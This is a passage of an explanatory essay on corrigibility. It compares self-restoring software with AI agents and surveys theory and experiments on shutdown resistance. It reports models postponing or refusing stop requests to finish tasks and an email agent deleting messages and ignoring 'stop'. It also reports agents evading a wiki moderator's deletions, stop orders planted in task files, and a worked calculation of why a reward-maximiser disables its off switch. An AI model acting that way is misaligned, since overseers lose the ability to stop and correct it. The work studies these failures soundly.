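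Passwords and accounts show that someone knows a secret or appears on a list, but not that the list is up to date or that the person is acting freely. The second-hand laptop is an example of an outdated list. A caller who pretends to be from technical support can talk an administrator into switching off the antivirus program, and Tamper Protection will accept the change because the administrator made it.

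A partial solution is to require less proof when a mistake would do less harm. Holtman mentions the emergency off switch on a self-driving car as an easy way to make a limited system correctable. That switch should not need a password, because a car stopped by a prankster can start again, while a passenger in danger may have only seconds. But uninstalling the car's software can wait for the owner. Separating stopping from uninstalling does not help with theft-recovery software, because even a short pause could give a thief enough time to disappear with the laptop.

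## Whether self-restoring software is incorrigible

Deleted software can return for different reasons that look the same to the user. A background assistant may be running again the next morning because an automatic repair process found a file missing and replaced it. Its maker may have written code to defeat removal because each installation earns money. Or the assistant may be a capable AI agent that worked out it could not finish its task once deleted, and copied itself elsewhere first. The theory of corrigibility deals mainly with agents that reason in this way, whereas the documented software cases involve automatic repair, makers who profit from installations, or both.

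### Three causes of the same behaviour

The difference between these causes shows when the user does something unexpected, such as deleting the scheduled task that restores the assistant.

| Cause | What brings the software back | If the user blocks that route | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring loop | A fixed rule that replaces missing parts | Nothing more happens | A change to the target state |
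| Profiting maker | Code that people wrote to defeat removal | The maker may release a version with a new route | A fine, lost customers or a change of policy |
| Reasoning agent | A plan the agent made because stopping would defeat its goal | The agent may look for another route at once | A goal that staying active no longer serves |

A loop that restores a removed assistant may also keep doing so for years after the assistant has stopped being useful to anyone. An agent that stayed active only to finish a task would have no reason to stay active once the task was done.

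Software can be restored in similar ways for different reasons, so finding a restoring loop on a computer doesn't establish why it is there. Direct Revenue's partners could reinstall its adware every day, much as a repair routine would, but they did so for money. An agent could also write such a loop to protect itself.

### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid being stopped

In *Rational agents have universal drives*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2013) imagines a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot that always chooses whatever leads to the most wins will try to stay plugged in, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. For the same reason, it would resist being changed to also play checkers, and might copy itself to other places so that losing one copy mattered less. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro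 (2007) had earlier called such tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

In the following example, this reasoning leads an agent to resist being stopped. The agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and there is a 30% chance that the user will stop it first. If it leaves the stop command alone, its expected reward is 0.70. Disabling the command in advance reduces its reward by 0.05 but guarantees that it finishes, so its expected reward becomes 0.95. An agent that only maximises expected reward will disable the command.

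In general, the agent gains by disabling the command if it loses less by doing so than the probability of a stop multiplied by the reward, a product of 0.30 here. If it would lose 0.40, it would leave the command alone, although it would still do better if nobody could stop it. Clark (2026) makes the same distinction in *The Veto Variable*. Human control lowers the expected success of an agent that regards its goal as settled, but the agent has an incentive to act only if it can weaken that control in a way that gains it more than it loses.

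One remedy is to reward the agent for being stopped. If it receives *s* whenever the user stops it, leaving the command alone is worth 0.70 + 0.30*s*, which exceeds 0.95 when *s* is above about 0.83. But if *s* is too high, the agent gains by getting itself stopped. The threshold is about 1.07 if provoking a stop also lowers its payoff by 0.05. Soares and colleagues prove for a more general model that an agent can prevent its own shutdown if the reward for it is too small, or cause it if the reward is too large.

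Setting *s* to 1, the value of finishing, works in this example but is unlikely to work everywhere. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single stream of rewards can make an agent meet all five criteria it takes from the 2015 paper across a class of environments where the agent can tamper with its own rewards, among other things. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for giving shutdown commands strict priority over all other tasks, so that no amount of reward for finishing could outweigh them.

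### Thornley's three theorems

The example assumes that the agent adds up expected rewards. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches similar conclusions from weaker assumptions. He writes about what agents want and prefer, but lets readers take this as shorthand for how they act.

He begins with an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Its choice affects only the probability of a press. The First Theorem states that an agent that prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent that prefers to be shut down will reliably try to cause one. This holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

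- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options it has.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account when choosing now.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.
- Shifting probability between outcomes it finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
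- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting A rather than B.

This result doesn't apply to an agent that has no preference about the button. The Second Theorem suggests that useful agents will rarely lack such a preference. It keeps the conditions about other options and about A, B and C, and adds completeness, which means that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. If two prospects are exactly equal, the slightest improvement to one makes the agent prefer it.

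Thornley's example is an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short or a long run. For a given running time, it always prefers more facts. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways. The agent can be neutral about at most six of these pairs, so in at least 30 it has a preference that might lead it to interfere with the shutdown button.

The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to interfere. It adds the condition that the agent is patient, meaning willing to accept less now for more later, and assumes that the agent cares only about its success at each step and the time of shutdown. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and does not mind whether an idle step comes before shutdown. It will then give up the 50 facts if this prevents a shutdown and lets it discover the 101. The more patient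 the agent, the more it will sacrifice. Designers can't simply make agents impatient, because an agent that never plans ahead is of little use.

Designers can use these theorems to identify what to change, since an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. Thornley found no condition that designers could clearly drop while keeping the agent useful and easy to shut down. He was exploring incomplete preferences, under which an agent could have no preference between a short run and a long one even if the long one became slightly better. Thorstad objects that agents trained this way would pass up chances to keep running even when they could do much more good with the extra time.

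### What a request to stop changes

Thorstad's main reply in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* is that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He does not dispute most of the theorem's conditions. He writes that his dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but prefers to drop it once told to. A request can change an agent's choice by giving it evidence that carrying on may do harm. It also makes tampering with the shutdown button an act of disobedience, so an agent that cares about people's wishes would no longer be indifferent to having tampered.

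Suppose that in the earlier example the user has asked the agent to stop, and ignoring the request still lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05. Finishing the task is worth −1 if the user has a good reason for the request and 1 otherwise. If the agent, given the request as evidence, assigns probability *r* to the user having a good reason, it expects 0.95 − 2*r* from ignoring the request and 0 from stopping, so it will stop if *r* is above 0.475. If finishing against a justified request were worth −100, it would stop once *r* reached about 1%.

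Thorstad is writing about existential catastrophe, where the stakes are so high that a slight suspicion should be enough to make an agent accept correction. His reply is weaker for everyday corrections, which most resemble the software cases. If a person deletes an assistant to free disk space, an agent that weighed only the likely harm might conclude that it could safely carry on. To accept the deletion, it would have to care about the person's wishes as such. Thorstad reasonably thinks it takes a further argument to show that agents will care so little about people's wishes that they ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. But an agent would have to care much more about those wishes to leave deleted software deleted than to heed such a warning.

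Thorstad has a similar complaint about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which suggests that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. The theorem assumes that all goals that fit the training equally well are equally likely. He writes that, on that assumption, an agent that had learned not to steal garden snakes might still steal an albino one.

Other critics doubt how much follows from Omohundro's argument. J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Clark quotes, concludes that an agent with randomly selected desires is no more likely than not to make choices that promote its survival. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we can infer little about how a particular agent will behave from a result about most of the goals an agent might have. Clark answers that if a goal takes time to achieve, an early shutdown necessarily sets it back. But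 he concedes that nobody can predict from this what the agent will do unless they know how large its incentive to avoid shutdown is.

### The off-switch game

A request can influence an agent only if the agent has left people a way to make one. In the worked example, the agent disabled the stop command before anyone had used it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would do better to leave its off switch working.

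In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a person but doesn't know how much a possible action is worth to them. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

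| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting at once because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and does better whenever it thinks the action could either help or do harm.

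The advantage depends on the stop carrying information about whether the action is good. Suppose that lightning, rather than a person, switched the robot off 40% of the time, whether the action was good or bad. Waiting would then be worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, less than the 2 from acting at once, so the robot would be right to protect itself from lightning.

A restoring loop treats every removal as an accident. The off-switch game assumes that the robot can recognise the stop as a person's decision, but many loops can't tell a deletion from a crash. Making them more "uncertain" would achieve nothing unless they also had a way to learn who had removed the component.

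Direct Revenue's staff knew that people were deliberately removing the program, but the company wanted it to stay installed. In the game, the robot benefits from waiting only because its goal is to do what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) identifies this requirement as a limitation of the result, because getting an AI system to pursue a person's interests is a difficult open problem.

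An agent could have the information and the right aim and still resist because it was too sure of itself. Suppose it believes with probability *q*, greater than one half, that the action is worth +10 and not −10, and the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case. Acting at once is worth 20*q* − 10, and waiting for the person to decide is worth 10*q* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only if *e* is less than 1 − *q*, which is the probability the agent gives to being wrong itself. At *q* = 0.6, waiting is better as long as the person is wrong less than 40% of the time. At *q* = 0.99, an error rate of 1% removes the advantage.

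An agent should not always wait for its user to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an agent could use the same reasoning when it merely thinks its user is behaving like a toddler. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when people are imperfectly rational, an agent will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

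Designers can't solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

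Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and let it learn what satisfies them. It might find that drugs do, start drugging people and resist anyone who tried to stop it. The agent would be uncertain about what satisfies people but certain that satisfaction was the right goal. An updater built on a confident but mistaken idea of what users want would have the same weakness, however much it learned about them.

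### Objections to the precedent

An updater has no goals and no model of its user, so none of this theory applies to it directly. Thornley makes a similar point about MuZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system. MuZero has no model of people shutting it down and no way to prevent it, so whether it shuts down depends on what they want, not on any goal it may have.

When deleted software reinstates itself, the user has lost control of it, even if the program has no goals. Carey and Everitt's obedience condition covers such a program because it requires only that shutdown always follow a request. But a reasoning agent would not necessarily behave the same way, so the software cases don't confirm Omohundro's argument or Thornley's theorems. They do show that removal can fail even when the theorems' conditions do not hold. An agent trained to be perfectly neutral about shutdown could still return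 if an ordinary program kept restarting it.

Another objection to calling such software incorrigible is that its makers can change it at will. Soares and colleagues make a similar point about the AI systems of 2015, which people could stop and modify as they liked when they found a bug. But Zoom's update couldn't reach people who had already deleted the application, and Lenovo's reached existing machines only if their owners installed it. Makers have less control once copies are on other people's computers, and users never had that control. The objection is stronger for an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers, where one change reaches every user.

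The most important difference between an updater and a powerful agent is that the updater cannot devise new ways to persist, so a person who finds all the ways it reinstates itself can block them. Thornley lists what a powerful agent might do instead: hide behaviour it expects people to dislike, mislead them, make threats, enlist other agents, build a decoy shutdown button or create versions of itself that ignore the real one. Designers could train an agent not to do these things, but it might learn to avoid only those particular methods, or its aversion might be too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity. Soares and colleagues object to penalties for deception on similar grounds, because an agent that still gains by deceiving people has a reason to search for methods the penalty does not cover.

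In the software cases, a company and its program together had goals, a model of the user and the ability to adapt, but these came from the people. Zango's adware allegedly returned under random file names, but someone at the company must have written the code that chose them. Engineers observed how users removed the software and devised countermeasures, which the program carried out. Adapting this way took meetings and software releases, whereas a capable agent could do it all within one system and much faster. These cases therefore probably understate how hard such an agent would be to remove, and they cannot show how likely it is to resist.

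When adware reinstates itself, the fault lies with the firm behind it, not the software, and the appropriate remedies are laws, fines and better uninstallers. But firms also build AI agents and decide when to stop them. Conitzer points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that an agent that defers to people is safe only if they can judge when to shut it down and then do so. They may be tempted to keep it running because they benefit from its work.

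He considers giving an AI system the primary goal of being shut down, with its useful work as a secondary goal. Its off switch would sit behind barriers that only a dangerously capable AI could get past. If a system did shut itself down, its developers might restart it and make the switch harder to reach, so people would be undoing a shutdown that the machine had accepted. The adware cases are therefore still a precedent even if firms are to blame, but a narrower one, showing what companies do when persistence is profitable.

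### What agents share with ordinary software

An agent consists of a trained model and the ordinary code around it. This code starts the model, passes the model's instructions to other programs, saves its progress and may restart it after a crash. If a user abruptly kills an agent that runs under a service supervisor, the supervisor may treat this as a failure and start the agent again. The agent then reads its saved notes and resumes the task. It has not decided to resist, and it may have no information that someone tried to stop it.

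Soares and colleagues' requirement that corrigibility extend to new subsystems somewhat supports this concern, because shutting down a model achieves little if other parts of the system carry on its work. The direct evidence is weaker. Chrome's model file and Claude Desktop's browser files both belong to AI products, but neither case involved an agent that returned to a task after its user had stopped it. They show that AI companies use the same kinds of installers and repair code as other software companies.

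Training may also produce something like a restoring loop inside the model. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) observes that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long projects. Developers therefore want persistence, but an agent that is too persistent may treat a shutdown order as another obstacle. Chin reports that researchers at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, have suggested that training on mathematics and coding may encourage this. Such training mostly rewards correct final answers, so it can also reward a model for getting around obstacles, including instructions.

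An over-persistent agent would treat a deliberate correction as a setback, much as a restoring loop treats a deliberate deletion as damage. Conitzer describes a related failure, in which an AI system postpones a shutdown until it has finished its other work because of earlier training or instructions to "always complete all objectives given".

A user can tell an agent, however, that the stop is deliberate and explain why, whereas a loop can only detect that a file is missing. This makes an agent's mistake easier to prevent. The Google DeepMind follow-up, in which clearer instructions ended the resistance, is consistent with this. But if an agent carries on after a plain request, its mistake is more worrying than a loop's, because it received the user's decision and acted against it.

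Chin's argument is a plausible explanation, but it doesn't show how often training has this effect. It is still the best reason to think that the precedent extends to a model's own behaviour as well as the code around it.

### Which conditions the software violates

Almost all of this software meets Soares and colleagues' four conditions with respect to its own programmers. The table instead shows whether it meets them with respect to the person who removed it or, in Absolute's case, the enrolled customer. The entry for Zango is based on the FTC's allegations.

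| Software | Tolerates being turned off | Does not deceive | Repairs safety measures or reports damage | Stays correctable, including its other parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom's web server | Fails | The company failed, through its release notes | Fails: it bypassed Safari's prompt | Fails: the server outlived the application |
| Chrome's AI model | Fails for manual deletion, passes for the off setting | No evidence of deception | Does not apply | Passes where the setting is available |
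| Claude Desktop's browser files | Probably fails | No evidence of deception | Does not apply | Probably fails |
| Zango's adware | Fails | Fails | No evidence | Fails |
| Lenovo Service Engine | Fails | No evidence of deception | Does not apply | Failed until Lenovo released a fix |
| Absolute's theft recovery | Passes | Passes | Passes: it restores protection the customer chose | Passes |

The software's most common corrigibility failure is that it does not tolerate being turned off. Nearly as often, it fails to remain correctable in all its parts, usually because a helper, an installer or firmware survives removal and restores the rest. A restoring loop can cause both failures without any bad faith.

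Self-restoring software is poor evidence about whether an agent would deceive people to avoid correction. Zango's adware had a misleading name in the Windows list of programs, but people chose that name. A program with no model of its users can display a false statement without being able to work out which false statement would mislead them.

The repair condition matters less for most of these programs, but Sony BMG's MediaMax failed it badly because its self-repair undid owners' fixes to its insecure folder.

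Much of this software is incorrigible if the word means failing to stay stopped when an authorised user stops it. Soares and colleagues, however, were mainly concerned with agents that have an incentive to resist correction and may find new ways to do so. A restoring loop has no such incentive. It undoes the user's decision because nobody programmed it to account for that decision, and an engineer can fix that without solving the shutdown problem.

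## How AI agents respond to being told to stop

Unlike a restoring loop, an AI agent can read a request to stop, so researchers can test how it responds. In recent experiments, the newest agents usually stopped. Their failure rate varied with the model, the task, the wording of the request and whether the agent could verify the sender.

### Stop requests in recorded tasks

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tests how models respond when told to stop partway through a task. The researchers cut recordings of agents at work partway through, add a request to stop, and give the result to the model being tested. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Its instructions identify the trusted operator's key, so a successful check shows that the request is genuine. The model can also stop without asking for a check.

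The recordings came from three collections, with 50 tasks or sessions from each. SWE-bench Verified consists of faults to repair in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 of jobs at a computer's command line, and SWE-chat of sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. There were six kinds of request:

- a plain "Stop now, please"
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer
- a production failure that required the agent's computing resources
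- a scheduled shutdown
- a notice that the team had cancelled the task
- an order to stop because the agent had used 95% of its token budget, the amount of text it may process

Biyani and colleagues inserted each request at ten positions in each recording and tested seven models, which makes 63,000 tests.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol stayed at or below 0.3% in every collection.

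In these figures, a reply is non-compliant only if the model postponed, refused or tried to keep working. In some other cases the model did none of these things but did not stop either, for instance because its reply was empty or garbled. Counting these cases as failures too, since the agent may still be running, raises the rates to 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3%. Some of the original failures, however, were hardly defiant. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers could classify, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

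Wording made a large difference for some models. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of the plain requests but only 1.0% of the cancellation notices. Across all models, cancellation notices produced the fewest failures in each of the three collections. That fits the idea that agents keep going because their work is unfinished, since a cancelled task leaves nothing worth finishing. But the six requests also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate this cause.

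Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to classify the reasons given in the non-compliant replies. In 26% of these replies on SWE-bench, 27% on Terminal-Bench and 34% on SWE-chat, the model put its task ahead of the request or explained that it had nearly finished. Kimi K3 confirmed that one scheduled shutdown was genuine but still postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". It treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation (38.6%) was that the request looked suspicious. Most of those replies came from Qwen, and few of them used the check that could have shown whether the request was genuine. Over half of the failures on SWE-bench came with no explanation, and the reasons that models did give may not be what caused their behaviour.

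Some models carried on even after the check had confirmed the request. This happened in 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, 25.1% on SWE-bench and 11.4% on Terminal-Bench. These cases are hard to excuse as doubt about who sent the request, but they made up less than 1% of all replies in each collection.

### When the agent cannot check who is asking

Before adding the signature check, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to verify anything. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 failed to comply in 23.0% of these tests, compared with 0% when the check was available. The two figures are not quite comparable, because without the check the researchers counted every reply other than a stop as a failure, including the kind they had set aside in the main tests. The middle columns of the table apply this stricter count to both conditions, giving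 Fable 5 a failure rate of 6.1% with the check and 23.0% without it. The runs without the check were also smaller, with about 300 replies per model.

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Official non-compliance, with check | Did not stop, with check | Did not stop, without check | Planted requests obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
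| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |

Six of the seven models stopped less often without the check. The seventh, DeepSeek, stopped more often, possibly because the check came with a stricter reply format that it often got wrong. About half of Fable 5's failures followed the budget warning. It disregarded that warning 70% of the time, but disregarded the human overseer's emergency halt only 4% of the time.

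The last column shows the opposite failure. Biyani and colleagues hid the overseer's emergency halt in material the agent read as part of its task, such as a data file or a piece of code. An agent should not obey text it finds in a file, because anyone who can edit the file could then switch the agent off. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 planted requests, whereas Qwen stopped for none.

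The models that obeyed genuine stop requests most reliably tended to be the easiest to stop with a fake one planted by the researchers. Qwen and Fable 5 almost never obeyed planted requests, but without the signature check they also ignored many real ones. Only DeepSeek kept both kinds of error fairly low, though 32 planted requests per model are too few for a precise ranking. The planted requests appeared only in runs without the signature check, so these results don't show whether the check would have protected Gemini. Makers of antivirus and theft-recovery software face a similar trade-off between obeying real requests and resisting fake ones.

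### What replayed tasks cannot show

In all these tests, the researchers blocked the commands the models tried to run. They counted a reply that chose "stop" as compliance, but no live process ended, and nothing could have restarted one. The tests therefore measure whether a model agrees to stop when asked, not whether an agent would stay stopped. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send the request, as the agent in Holtman's simulated car factory did by lobbying, would score as perfectly compliant.

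The recordings also limit the tests in other ways. A model tested on SWE-chat may be continuing work that a different model began, and all three collections concern software development. A model may also recognise the test and behave better than usual. To estimate this risk, Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate from 0 to 1 how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.79 with the stop request included, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. The other two collections averaged 0.95 and 0.98. SWE-chat therefore seemed the most realistic to the judges, but their ratings do not show whether the tested models recognised the test.

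In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) interrupted agents assigned to check the health of a live server and write a summary. After its first or second command, each agent received an order to halt, either in that command's output or as a message in the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both much older than the models in ShutdownMod, stopped in none of 40 trials. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job.

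How the order arrived affected whether the agents noticed it. When it came as a message, all 20 agents mentioned it in their final report, but none had stopped. When it came in the command output, none of the 20 mentioned it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time on the same task, so the result for the OpenAI models does not hold for agents in general. Munirathinam also tested a program that watched for the order and ended the agent's session itself. It worked in all 120 trials across six models, while only 23% of agents stopped when the decision was left to them.

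Munirathinam counts it as a failure to comply when an agent ignores an instruction to stop in command output, whereas Biyani and colleagues count it as a mistake when an agent obeys one in a data file. Both judgments are reasonable, but an agent that sees only the text has little basis for telling the two situations apart. Software that automatically restores a missing file has a similar problem, because the file's absence alone doesn't show whether the user deleted it on purpose.

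### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) describes an experiment in which some models resisted shutdown and kept working on a list of problems. The experiment raised the question of whether agents resist in order to survive, which is separate from how often they resist. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, without being told which took priority. BlueDot, an organisation that trains people in AI safety, summarises the researchers' view as instruction ambiguity rather than self-preservation.

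The DeepMind researchers found that the models stopped resisting once the instructions put shutdown first. The models still complied when told they would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, which ought to provoke a model that valued its own survival. The models also complied when the shutdown came after the task, so that nothing was left to finish. In its written reasoning, Gemini often suspected a trick, in which getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

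Members of the Palisade team behind the original experiment replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive. They too thought the models were mostly trying to complete their tasks. But the DeepMind wording had not eliminated resistance in every model they tried, and they doubted that finding an instruction that did would show much. With enough attempts, someone can probably find a prompt that suppresses almost any single behaviour, but the next situation may need a different prompt.

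The two teams agree about the likely cause and disagree mainly about how reassuring it is. A model that resists only to finish an assigned task is still reasoning like Omohundro's chess robot, and it could reach the same conclusion with every new task. The optimistic reply is that people who can set a model's goal in plain language can also set limits on it, including that an instruction to stop always comes first. Such limits would not work for a goal the model had acquired in training and carried from one task to the next. They would also work less well if people had to foresee each situation in which the model might resist.

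ShutdownMod provides some evidence for a drive to complete tasks but does not settle the argument. As Biyani and colleagues acknowledge, all the goals in its tests came from the instructions, so the tests could not reveal a goal acquired in training. The model that classified the stated reasons answered eight questions about each reply, none about a wish to keep running. Even verified requests left some ambiguity, because the instructions listed postponing and refusing among the permitted replies and did not specify that a stop outranked the task. A model that asked for time to submit its work was therefore using an option it had been offered. Ignoring the request and issuing more commands is harder to excuse on those grounds.

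Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he thinks most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models in the original experiment could count as evidence against widespread resistance. A model finishing a few sums after a confusing notice is weak evidence about the catastrophes that concern him, but better evidence about everyday failures, in which an agent finishes a job its user no longer wants.

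### Agents that kept going outside experiments

The clearest everyday case of an agent failing to stop happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. In February 2026 she let an agent built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on one's own computer, sort through her e-mail, having told it to ask before acting. According to Goldman (2026), it had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on the real one it began deleting messages without asking. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but it carried on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as telling it afterwards that she couldn't stop it "until I killed all the processes on the host". The agent replied that it had broken her instruction and that she was right to be upset.

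Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that Yue suspects the size of her real inbox triggered compaction. Compaction shortens a long conversation to make room for more, and it can drop an instruction that the user considers essential. If she is right, the agent lost the instruction to ask first, and the fault lay partly in the code that manages the model's memory. That would explain why the agent began deleting without permission. It is a weaker explanation for why the agent continued after she sent new orders from her phone, unless the program was slow to pass them to the model. The agent stopped once Yue ended its processes, and no background service reinstated it.

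Agents run by OpenAI came closer to reinstatement in the spring of 2026, when they began using a German wiki to store information and exchange messages. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, dates their first successful edit to 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages, and the agents responded by putting up backups. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that one agent detected that the deletions were in alphabetical order and gave its backup page a name that would come last. OpenAI has called the behaviour misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued something their developers did not intend.

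A restoring loop could also have replaced the deleted pages, but it would not have worked out the moderator's method and planned around it. The agents seem to have done this without a scheduler or an updater acting for them. The case still does not meet the definition of reinstatement, because the agents restored text rather than software, and a moderator protecting the site, rather than the agents' user, had removed it. It does show that agents can treat a deletion as an obstacle even when they have enough information to recognise it as deliberate. The editing ended on 22 June, a day after visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own network first appeared.

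A delay in stopping an AI agent is not always evidence that the agent resisted. In another incident that year, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a training environment and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Such a delay can occur because the agent evades its overseers, because nobody has noticed it yet, or because the people on duty have trouble finding the right process to end.

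Larger collections of incidents add little on this question. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, that documented nearly 700 cases, including ignored instructions, evaded safeguards, deception and unauthorised deletion of files. The total is not a count of shutdown resistance, because an agent can ignore an instruction about how to do its work and still stop when told to. The cases also came from conversations that people shared online, and people are more likely to share an alarming conversation than one in which the agent stopped.

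METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a research group that tests AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR rates each case for overreach and deception, and 25 involve both. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence. METR does not rate whether the agents resisted being stopped.

Few cases of agents continuing after being told to stop are well documented. In none of those described here did an agent restart after its user had ended it, or restore a change that its user had reversed. Such cases may be rare, or people may not report them. If a scheduler restarted an agent overnight, the user might mistake it for an ordinary software fault and have no reason to tell a journalist.

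### How often anyone stops a harmful system

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) asked what had stopped AI systems that caused harm. Two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, independently classified 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez settled disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and excluded incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80%.

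That figure is very weak evidence about resistance, because in most of these incidents there was no stop for the system to resist. Perez counts a case as having no stop if the harm ran its course, even if the owner withdrew the system afterwards. One example is a security robot that bumped into a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. In 340 of the 972 cases, someone could have stopped the system and did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Usually the authority was missing, but for agentic systems it was usually the technology.

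Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In 2022, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting the same political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither is a clear case of an agent defending itself, because the car may have been following a rule about where it could safely wait, and first attempts to fix any faulty program can fail.

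The database is poorly suited to measuring how often agents resist being stopped, so its two cases in 1,213 are weak evidence that resistance is very rare. It contains only publicly reported incidents, and a stop that prevented harm is less likely to be included. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or earlier, before most people had access to capable agents. Perez used a copy from May 2026, which predates the moderator's deletions on the German wiki. Only 120 incidents involved agentic systems, a category that includes driverless cars and patrol robots. Of the 30 such systems that lacked the technology to stop them, 23 were vehicles or robots and six were software agents.

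The classification is also uncertain. In about 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop would have been feasible in only 60%. Perez rechecked 24 of the cases they agreed on, chosen for being difficult or important, and changed five. Errors of that size would not overturn the finding that most harmful systems kept running without a stop. They matter much more for a category with two incidents, because moving one incident in or out would change the count by half.

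## How to make a removal last

Software that stops when told to may still come back, because the code that restores it has no record that someone removed it on purpose. Engineers can add a removal record, which the program checks before restoring a component. If there is a record for that component, the program doesn't restore it.

Without a record of what the user removed, a restoring loop puts back T \ A, everything in the target state T that is missing from the actual state A. With a set R of recorded removals, it puts back only T \ (A ∪ R). In the earlier example of a text editor, turning off the grammar helper took it out of T, but the next version of the editor may have a new T that includes it again. R is stored separately, so an update can replace T and leave R unchanged. If a crash destroys the helper on another computer, where the user hasn't removed anything, R is empty and the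 loop restores the helper.

### Tombstones in databases

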